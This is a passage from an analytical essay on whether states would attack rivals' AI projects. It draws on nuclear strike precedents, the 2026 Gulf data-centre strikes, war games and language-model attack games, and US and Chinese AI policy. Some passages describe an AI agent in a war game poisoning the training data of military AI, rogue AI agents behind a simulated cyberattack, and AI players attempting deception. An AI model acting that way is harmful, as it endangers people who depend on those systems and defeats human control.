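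In Copeland's theory, a declining state with a single great rival has the strongest temptation to attack, and some Americans clearly felt it. The United States did not attack, partly because it had no plan for a quick victory, as Lee's study of earlier power shifts would suggest. Its decline was also limited to one weapon, and its economy remained far larger than the Soviet Union's.

### The Chinese programme, 1961 to 1964

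The Kennedy administration came closer to planning an attack. Declassified documents described by the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, show that the president and his top advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations against China's nuclear sites. American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. According to Fuhrmann, the options included dropping Taiwanese saboteurs into China and using tactical nuclear weapons.

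In July 1963 Kennedy also told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help limit the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy was considering a military strike or only political pressure.

The strongest argument against an attack was that a Chinese bomb would change little. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study of October 1963 held that nuclear weapons would have "direct military value" to China in deterring an attack on its territory. The study also argued that even with intercontinental missiles, China would remain far weaker than the United States, and Washington would still face much the same kinds of border wars and revolutionary movements, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study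 Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). The study concluded that "present policies require no change", and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

Doubts about the intelligence were justified too. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe a huge American effort to learn about China's nuclear programme. But in August 1964 American analysts wrongly judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so an attack on its plutonium production would not have stopped the test.

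In 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border conflict, even though China already had the bomb. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react, and the Nixon administration made clear that it disapproved. American hawks had also wanted to attack China, to prevent a later war. That war never came, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

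The 1963 study is reassuring about AI only if officials would reach the same conclusion about AGI. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI is a modern version of that conclusion. But a president who believed that AI would give China a decisive strategic advantage could accept everything the State Department wrote about China's bomb and still want to attack China's data centres.

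### Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, nine months after an Iranian attack on it had largely failed. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were supposed to verify. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) traces the "Begin doctrine" to this decision.

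The raid closed Iraq's most visible route to a bomb, but nobody knows how much time it gained. Saddam Hussein afterwards put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium. During the Gulf War ten years later, American bombers left some nuclear facilities untouched because the United States did not know where they were, or even that they existed. Scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or turned a half-hearted effort into a determined one. In the short run, it did Israel little harm. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona in response but could not persuade Iraq or the Soviet Union to help.

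Israel had a clearer success in Syria, where in September 2007 it destroyed a reactor that the Syrians were building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Hardly any leaders condemned the Israeli raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins to hide what it had been building and never rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's government to avoid retaliating.

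Israel needed to destroy only one building each in Iraq and Syria, and neither government was close to a bomb. Attacking that early made the strikes easier to carry out but harder to justify. An attacker that waits for stronger evidence will usually face more sites, better defences and engineers who already know how to rebuild. The dilemma is worse with AI, because evidence of a model's abilities may not exist until the developer has finished training it.

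### Iran, from sabotage to war

Iran spread its programme over several sites and put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. The first major attack on the programme was Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing their operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Estimates of how long this delayed the programme range from a few months to about two years.

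Stuxnet is the closest precedent for covert sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran continued to enrich uranium and later built better centrifuges. In 2012 hackers linked to Iran disrupted American banks' websites and wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and missile bases and killed nuclear scientists. The United States then attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with bombers and cruise missiles. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and struck an American base in Qatar after giving warning. The fighting stopped after 12 days.

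Officials disagreed sharply about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel's atomic energy commission said they had set Iran back "by many years", while the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Unnamed officials told CNN that most of the centrifuges had survived, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Governments could not agree on the damage even though inspectors had visited the programme for decades. They would struggle even more to judge how far an attack had set back a secret AI project.

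The attack also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. A year later, the agency had no information on the stockpile and could not inspect the bombed sites, according to AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

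Iran had stayed just short of building a bomb, partly in the hope that the ability to build one would deter its enemies. The strategy failed and helped provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues. It is less clear whether the attack made Iran more determined to build a bomb. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) expected many in Tehran to demand one because Iran's conventional forces had failed to protect the country. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, thought Iranians who preferred to keep the option open without building a bomb might also gain influence.

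The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, eight months after the first campaign. They killed Iran's supreme leader and other top officials, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). This time the retaliation affected the whole world. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz and caused oil shocks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?*. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the two countries signed an initial deal in June that called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. They were still negotiating an end to the war in November, and Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) described days of talks without a breakthrough.

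The second campaign had wider aims than stopping a bomb, so it does not prove that the first delayed Iran by only eight months. But even if the "many years" estimate was right, the attackers were at war with Iran again after eight months.

### Data centres under fire

Analysts believe the 2026 war also included the first deliberate air strikes on commercial data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage. The outages disrupted banks, payments and delivery apps across the region.

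RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati sites. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out how such centres supported enemy forces. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, but Iran probably did not know whether these buildings were used for military work. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors, harm America's allies and disrupt daily life. Nothing suggests Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing AGI, so these were not preventive attacks on an AI programme.

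Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain are still the best available evidence on the effects of bombing a data centre. In September, Amazon said that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, and it was still trying to repair two others (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Fences and guards do not stop drones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says that destroying some of the cooling equipment can shut down a whole site (quoted in Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

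Most customers in the Emirates, however, moved their work to other regions by restoring backups or copying data that had survived. Customers without copies elsewhere fared worse, and Amazon gave up on recovering what remained in Bahrain. The Gulf strikes suggest that work can continue after the building where it was done is lost. A frontier developer could easily keep copies of its model in several places, though finding enough spare chips to continue training it would be harder.

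The strikes also hit countries that had not started the war. American companies plan to build some of their largest AI data centres in the Gulf, so a war between the United States and China could reach the region too.

### Who gets attacked, and when

| Target | Stage of the programme | Delay | Retaliation | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor not yet running | Disputed | None at the time | Began a larger, secret programme |
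| Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet running | Apparently permanent | None | Razed the site |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Enriching uranium | Months to two years | Probably cyberattacks | Replaced the centrifuges |
| Iran, June 2025 | Could build a bomb fairly soon | Months to many years | Missiles at Israel and a US base | Restricted inspections |
| Iran, 2026 | Damaged, with an unknown stockpile | Unknown | Strikes across the Gulf; Hormuz closed | Signed an initial deal, but was still negotiating an end to the war in November |

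The attacks on unfinished reactors did the attackers the least harm, partly because they came early and partly because Iraq was already at war and Syria was weak. Iran, by contrast, had a large missile force. A government that concluded from Osirak and al Kibar that early strikes are safe could be badly wrong about a stronger country.

Powerful states' programmes were much safer from attack. Great powers considered attacking another great power's nuclear programme three times, and held back each time. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's. Fuhrmann's survey records only one attack on nuclear facilities in a nuclear-armed state, Iraq's firing of missiles towards Dimona in 1991. The missiles missed by a wide margin, and Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition.

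Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Wartime attacks often failed, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. But attacking carries much less political risk during a war. Strikes on American or Chinese data centres are therefore more likely to come during a conflict over Taiwan than as a sudden raid in peacetime. In such a conflict, a general could see a data centre as a target without believing in superintelligence.

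### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Three peaceful outcomes among great powers are too few to show that an attack is very unlikely. If each crisis had a 20% chance of ending in an attack, all three would still end without one about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Even if the chance were 50% each time, all three would end peacefully one time in eight. The three cases are also not fully independent, since the fear of a general nuclear war was present in all of them.

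The sample is also skewed. States tend to attack the programmes they think they can destroy, so the results are weak evidence about harder targets. Some governments may never have started a programme because they expected an attack, and the record omits those successes of deterrence. Successful sabotage may also remain secret, in which case the record undercounts covert operations and over-represents the ones that were discovered.

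The targets also differ. Bombing a nuclear or AI programme doesn't destroy the knowledge behind it, which is presumably why Israel killed Iranian scientists. But a nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium however skilled its scientists are, while an AI developer can restore its model from a copy and use better algorithms to work with fewer chips.

Civilian use offers only limited protection. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the power plant that Iran was building at Bushehr. A 1977 international agreement restricts attacks on nuclear power plants but does not mention data centres. RUSI explains that, under the general laws of war, an attacker may hit a data centre that also does military work if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians.

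A data centre that trains a frontier model may also run hospitals' software and process payments. An attack on it would therefore harm many more people than the raid on Osirak did and give the country attacked more reason to retaliate. A country whose banks and factories run on AI also has strong commercial reasons to rebuild. Syria could abandon al Kibar without its people noticing, but neither the United States nor China could give up its large data centres so easily.

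## War games and simulated crises

In a war game, people play the role of decision-makers and respond to a crisis as it unfolds. In the simplest kind, a tabletop exercise, they sit in a room and talk through what they would do. These games are the closest substitute for watching a real government decide whether to attack a rival's AI project.

### American officials facing a Chinese lead

RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. RAND picks ten to 16 players for their careers and knowledge. They act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear intelligence reports about a crisis, discuss options and recommend a response. A second turn changes the situation. The exercise takes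 two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, writing for RAND after the first year, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

RAND ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times, in which American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. A separate report on the results, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), found that players' recommendations depended on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage, the gain from reaching AGI before a rival state. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's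 normal procedures. The belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China.

This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the expected shift in power is one of the main influences on a decision to attack. Players had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's announcement were technically credible, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. In a real crisis, the choice between restraint and aggression could depend on a technical question that decision-makers cannot answer.

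RAND's game Breakwater, published in April 2026, simulates choices under uncertainty about AI progress. Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is especially dangerous. A game could test that view by giving some groups good information about the rival's progress and others very little.

The players in Two Moonshots also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. In the extended version of Tan's model, fear of a catastrophe was instead a reason to attack. This is probably because the countries in the model cannot make a deal, whereas RAND's players could at least recommend one.

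Cyber Surprise, published in March 2026, describes a war game in which China suddenly takes the lead in AI hacking. Officials and analysts played it six times and favoured acquiring the Chinese model or disrupting it. A government afraid of being hacked could use a copy of the model to find its own weak points. Disruption would gain time but leave those weak points in place. Both responses are closer to the espionage and covert sabotage at the bottom of the escalation ladder than to missile strikes. This partly supports the forecast in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that states would interfere with a rival's AI, but it does not show that the threat of interference would have deterred China.

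In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government struggles to identify the attacker. About a week later in game time, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Until then, some players suspected China and others suspected terrorists or a rogue AI, and Smith and colleagues report that the players' preferred responses were "very different and mutually incompatible". A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against China for an attack that no state had made. Covert sabotage would create the same danger, particularly if a country had already warned that it might sabotage its rival.

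### When the other side has players too

All the players in these RAND exercises are on the American side, and the scenario determines what China does. The exercises can therefore show what American officials might ask for, but not how Beijing would react. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door simulation of a US-China crisis in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Without a Chinese team, the organisers might have recorded the same move as successful de-escalation.

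Intelligence Rising is a game in which governments and technology companies race to develop advanced AI. It typically has four teams, and its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. The players' motive resembles the one Copeland attributes to declining states.

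However, "sometimes" doesn't show how often this happens. The lessons come from the facilitators' experience of many games, and dramatic attacks are easier to remember than cautious diplomacy. The facilitators also found that disrupting the semiconductor supply makes the situation less stable and slows AI progress without stopping it. The slowdown is consistent with the earlier estimate that destroying chips would delay progress by months rather than years, though the game's rules partly determine how much damage a disruption does. Companies in the game often emphasise safety when talking to governments but neglect it internally. A government that relied on its own companies' assurances might therefore underestimate how alarming their work looked to other countries.

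*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Players took the parts of governments, companies and the AIs themselves, so someone had an interest in deceiving everyone else. The exercises helped the writers find moves they might not have thought of alone, but they are not independent support for the scenario because the writers used them to construct it. In the exercises that Abecassis saw, mutual sabotage only slowed both countries, a less dramatic outcome than in either version of *AI 2027*. That result seems more plausible for a contest in which neither side can do lasting damage.

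Two exercises at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated cyberattacks, but not an attack on a frontier AI project. In July 2026, members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China. It began by disrupting the contractors who move supplies for the American military. On the third move, it attacked the training data and model inputs of undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo.

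Red Kraken points to the AI that armed forces depend on, a target that most of the debate about MAIM neglects. An attacker who cannot get into a frontier lab may still be able to corrupt these military systems. This resembles Delaney's suggestion of planting hidden flaws so that generals stop trusting their models. But corrupting military AI would do little to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, so a government that mainly feared the frontier project would still have a reason to attack it.

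### Why six games do not give a probability

RAND says the purpose of its series is preparedness, and Girven says the goal is not prediction. Smith and colleagues planned to analyse trends only once they had enough runs of a scenario. That caution is justified, because if one group in three would recommend an attack, there is still about a 9% chance ((2/3)⁶) that none would in six runs. A thousand runs would fix that problem, but a more basic one would remain because the organisers choose the crisis. At best, the results show how often people like these players would attack in that crisis, not how often it would occur.

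Players also know that their decisions have no real consequences, whereas a president considering a strike would have to think about the dead, the next election and the chance of nuclear retaliation. Some people become bolder when nothing is at stake. Others may act more responsibly than they would in office, because colleagues are watching and nobody has threatened their country. Because it is hard to tell which effect is larger, analysts cannot simply assume that real leaders would be less aggressive than the players.

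The players' discussions are more informative than the tally of their decisions. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, argues that a game played only once or twice is valuable partly because players can explain afterwards how and why they made their decisions. The six runs in Two Moonshots show that believing in a first-mover advantage can lead an experienced person to accept more risk, though they cannot show what share of American officials believe in one. The runs also reveal gaps, such as the lack of any quick way to check a company's claim to have built AGI.

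Researchers can get firmer answers by designing a game as an experiment and running it many times. Another article in War on the Rocks describes two such games. Signal produced data on how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation, and Tantalus compares deterrence in cyberspace with other kinds. In a similar game about AI, researchers could tell half the groups that the rival's project is in one data centre and the other half that it is spread over a hundred. If the first half attacked more often, that would support Burdette and Demelash's claim that the expected effectiveness of an attack matters. The experiment would not give the real probability of war, but the difference between the groups would be easier to trust than either group's rate of attack alone.

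### Language models that can attack first

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the players with language models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a repeated game. In each round, the players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. As in Root's prisoner's dilemma, each player's best outcome is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks.

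The victim of a surprise attack cannot punish the attacker in the next round, as it could in Root's repeated game, so the models have much the same incentive to attack first as Fearon's gunslingers. Neither player becomes stronger or weaker over time, so the game does not fully model preventive war. A model might attack to avoid being attacked first, but it has no future decline to prevent.

Chupilkin tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on a basic game and three variations. In the first variation there was a third player, in the second the players were told that the game would last exactly ten periods, and in the third they could send public messages. The other versions also stopped after ten periods if nobody attacked, but the players didn't know this. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

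| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 27 |
| Three players, unknown length | 65 of 80 (81%) | 59 | 51 |
| Two players, known length | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 52 |
| Two players with messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 7 |

War was more common with three players than with two, which appears to support Waltz against Deutsch and Singer. Some of the increase is to be expected, though, because a third player is one more that could attack. GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75% of its two-player games. If its copies decided independently, each must have attacked about half the time (1 − 0.5² = 75%). A third copy that behaved the same way would raise the rate to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), or 17 or 18 games out of 20, and the actual number was 19. For this model, having one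 more potential attacker may explain most of the increase.

Sonnet did change its behaviour, fighting no wars in the basic game but six in its 20 games with three players. Its recorded reasoning also showed more concern about other players attacking first. But the experiment is a poor test of the argument that more powers make war less likely. It leaves out the alliances and limited attention that Deutsch and Singer's argument relies on. The first attack also ends the game for everyone, so a third power cannot take advantage of an attacker weakened by war, which is the risk that Copeland thinks restrains a declining state.

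Wars also came later on average with three players, after about 0.5 peaceful periods instead of 0.02. But 59 of the 65 wars still began immediately, so the delay comes entirely from the other six, two of which began in the tenth period. All six could be Sonnet's, since it fought exactly six wars. If so, the average rose only because a previously peaceful model had started to fight, while the aggressive models attacked as early as before.

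Letting the players exchange messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. Some models used the messages to build trust. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one period in advance, which would have prevented surprise attacks if the players had followed the rule. Chupilkin concludes that communication helped the players signal their intentions and reciprocate restraint.

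The timing makes me doubt this explanation. A player could read the other's message only in the next period, yet almost all of the reduction came in the first period, when wars fell from 51 to 33. The models therefore started fewer wars before they had read any messages. They may have expected talking to help later, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made them think about cooperation. Messages may have helped keep the peace after that, but peace after the first period was already stable without them. The result is therefore weak evidence that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would prevent an attack.

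### The missing numbers in the payoffs

Telling the players when the game would end led to war every time. Some reasoned backwards from the last period. Attacking is clearly best then, so there is no future cooperation to protect in the period before, and the same logic applies to each earlier period. Gemini concluded that attacking at once was the only rational strategy.

That conclusion depends on how much each outcome is worth, because payoffs add up over several periods. Chupilkin gave the models only the ranking of the outcomes, to avoid choosing arbitrary values. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each period, and a player gets nothing more after the game ends. In the ninth period, a player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4. A player who waits gets 3, plus 2 when both attack in the tenth, for a total of 5, so peace can last until the final period. If the outcomes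 are instead worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, the ranking is the same, but attacking in the ninth period yields 2 and waiting yields only 1, so the players should attack from the start.

The models had to infer what kind of game they were playing. GPT-5's reasoning tended to focus on avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet's often treated peace as a source of continuing benefits that an attack would end. Governments would similarly have to decide what kind of contest they were in over AI. A leader who expects a strike to end the contest permanently will judge it very differently from one who expects to lose years of trade and then face the same rival again.

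### Why a model is not a president

The choice of model affected the rate of war more than anything else Chupilkin varied except a known end date. In the basic game, GPT-5 went to war 95% of the time and Sonnet never did. Adding a third player raised the overall rate by only 16 percentage points. A researcher simulating both governments would therefore conclude that war was nearly certain if they used GPT-5 and expect peace if they used Sonnet. The experiment doesn't show which model behaves more like an American president or a Chinese general secretary.

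The direction of the effects was more consistent. A third player made war more likely for all four models, and messages did not make it more likely for any of them. But language models learn from text that includes game theory and writing about international relations. When a model explains its attack by "backward induction", it may be repeating the theory that the experiment was supposed to test. Real leaders have other habits of thought, and their advisers, voters and generals may refuse to cooperate. Chupilkin accepts that the results are not direct evidence of how states behave, and recommends using such experiments to explore theories and generate hypotheses.

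More realistic games have proved hard to interpret. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, put language models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and could remember what the enemy had done before. They attempted deception and intimidation, and produced about 760,000 words of reasoning. Researchers can study that reasoning, but the explanation a model gives for a decision is not necessarily what caused it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players in a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and argue that researchers do not yet know why AI players escalate.

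Some games also use a language model as the umpire. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's output then determines both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. If the umpire decides that a small cyberattack has blacked out a city, the players will respond to a disaster the model invented. Matlin argues that no game of this kind should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. Chupilkin's fixed rules avoid the problem, but they leave out almost everything a government would argue about before attacking a data centre.

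## What governments have said and done

The theory of preventive war and RAND's exercises both suggest that a decision to attack would depend heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. The American and Chinese governments have published plans and made speeches about AI, but their decisions about which chips to sell, whom to hack and what to fund are often a better guide to their beliefs.

### Washington's race

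In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the most explicit official call for a race. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, reports that the commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition conflates matching most people with surpassing the best people at everything, which would be closer to superintelligence.

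The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later became an under secretary of state, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That is a reason to want AGI, but it doesn't show that Beijing was trying to get it first.

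The commission's members were still promoting the idea in February 2025, when Axios (2025) found broad bipartisan interest in outcompeting China but little in regulating AI. That November, President Trump created the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission is meant to speed up scientific research with the Energy Department's computers and data, not to reach AGI before China. In December, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI, including rivals' progress toward it.

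Trump often talks as if AI were a contest with a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote his words from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", along with a promise that the United States would stay ahead of China. The same month, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". A leader who believes in the prize but not the danger has a reason to race, but less reason to sabotage a rival, at least while the United States is ahead, because he doesn't fear a runaway Chinese AI.

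Trump's tone on AI's dangers changed during the autumn. On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to judge how close China was to AGI, but the task force falls far short of a Manhattan Project. In early November, Reuters reported Trump saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed robust regulation. All of these statements reflect a wish to stay ahead of China, but in none of them did Trump threaten a Chinese laboratory.

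Chinese readers may still see American policy as more planned than it is. An article in China-US Focus, which a Hong Kong foundation publishes, treats American policy since the Obama years as one continuous strategy. It describes a 2019 executive order as strengthening American leadership "in the AGI domain", though the order was about AI in general. If officials in Beijing read the order the same way, they may think the United States has been racing to AGI for much longer than it has.

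### Export controls

Export controls are the one American policy openly meant to slow China's AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many tools for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling chips. He also describes a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first gets something like AGI wins.

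The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. It has since allowed sales of the much stronger H200 for 25%. Janet Egan and James Sanders, writing for CNAS, warn that these sales threaten a key American advantage. Egan and Michelle Nie would also restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly, because this would limit China's own chip production for years, while a ban on chips affects what it can buy today.

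These chip sales suggest that the administration does not really expect AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years. If it did, it would be foolish to sell its main rival the means to build AGI in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Administration officials argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. That argument makes sense in a long commercial contest, but little sense in a short race to AGI.

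China has similar leverage through rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced export controls on them. Beijing would have reviewed each export meant for the most advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses. Within weeks, after Trump and Xi met, China agreed to suspend the rules for a year.

Export controls don't appear on the escalation ladder of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), perhaps because they are legal and nonviolent. But they can increase the fear that leads to preventive war, since a country that is losing access to chips can expect to fall further behind. In 1941 an American oil embargo helped persuade Japan's leaders to attack while they still had fuel. Chip controls are milder than that embargo because China's army and economy can run without Nvidia's products, but this could change if AI became essential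 to both.

### Whether Beijing is racing

China's official plans for AI are ambitious, but they are mostly about using it. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" directive of August 2025 calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

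An earlier Politburo statement, from April 2023, seems to point the other way. Five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called on officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translations usually give this as "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. In the same sentence, the Politburo told officials to guard against risks.

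Chinese experts disagree about how to reach AGI. American Affairs describes a school that favours "embodied AI", meaning robots and self-driving cars that improve by interacting with the physical world. Its supporters tend to think that scaling up language models will not lead to AGI. The current Five-Year Plan mentions their approach. But the most influential view may be that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so being first matters less than using it throughout the economy.

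Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) describes an effort that covers everything from chips to applications. *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from Chan's newsletter High Capacity, adds that Chinese tech leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers seem less focused on a race than their American counterparts. Both pieces reflect one expert's view, but Mazarr found much the same in most reports on Chinese officials' thinking.

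The evidence on the other side comes mainly from companies. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, also printed an essay by two scholars from the National Defence University on how AGI would change war. It appeared in a column that had run to more than 70 instalments by 2023, so it is better evidence of professional interest among officers than of a decision to race.

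Beijing's treatment of American chips suggests that it is not rushing to reach AGI. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged risk that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Turning away chips that Chinese laboratories wanted would make more sense if Beijing expected a long contest, because it would then want domestic chipmakers to have the customers.

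Beijing's silence is weaker evidence, because a government that was racing might well keep quiet. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing, and that its official texts would look this calm half the time if it were and 90% of the time if it were not. Reading the texts should lower that estimate only to about 19%. Texts written for foreigners deserve even less weight. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), CISS, a Tsinghua University institute, urges the two countries to work together, and it would probably have done so whatever Beijing was planning.

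Changes in behaviour would be more informative. If Beijing merged its leading AI companies, gave one project most of the country's best chips or stopped developers from publishing their weights, the claim that it had joined a race would be much more believable. But Chinese companies still compete with each other and release the weights of many of their best models. On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing wants to be strong in AI but has not organised itself to reach superintelligence first.

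### Superpowers and AGI

CNAS published Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Stokes is deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States and China would then do. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

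Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power:

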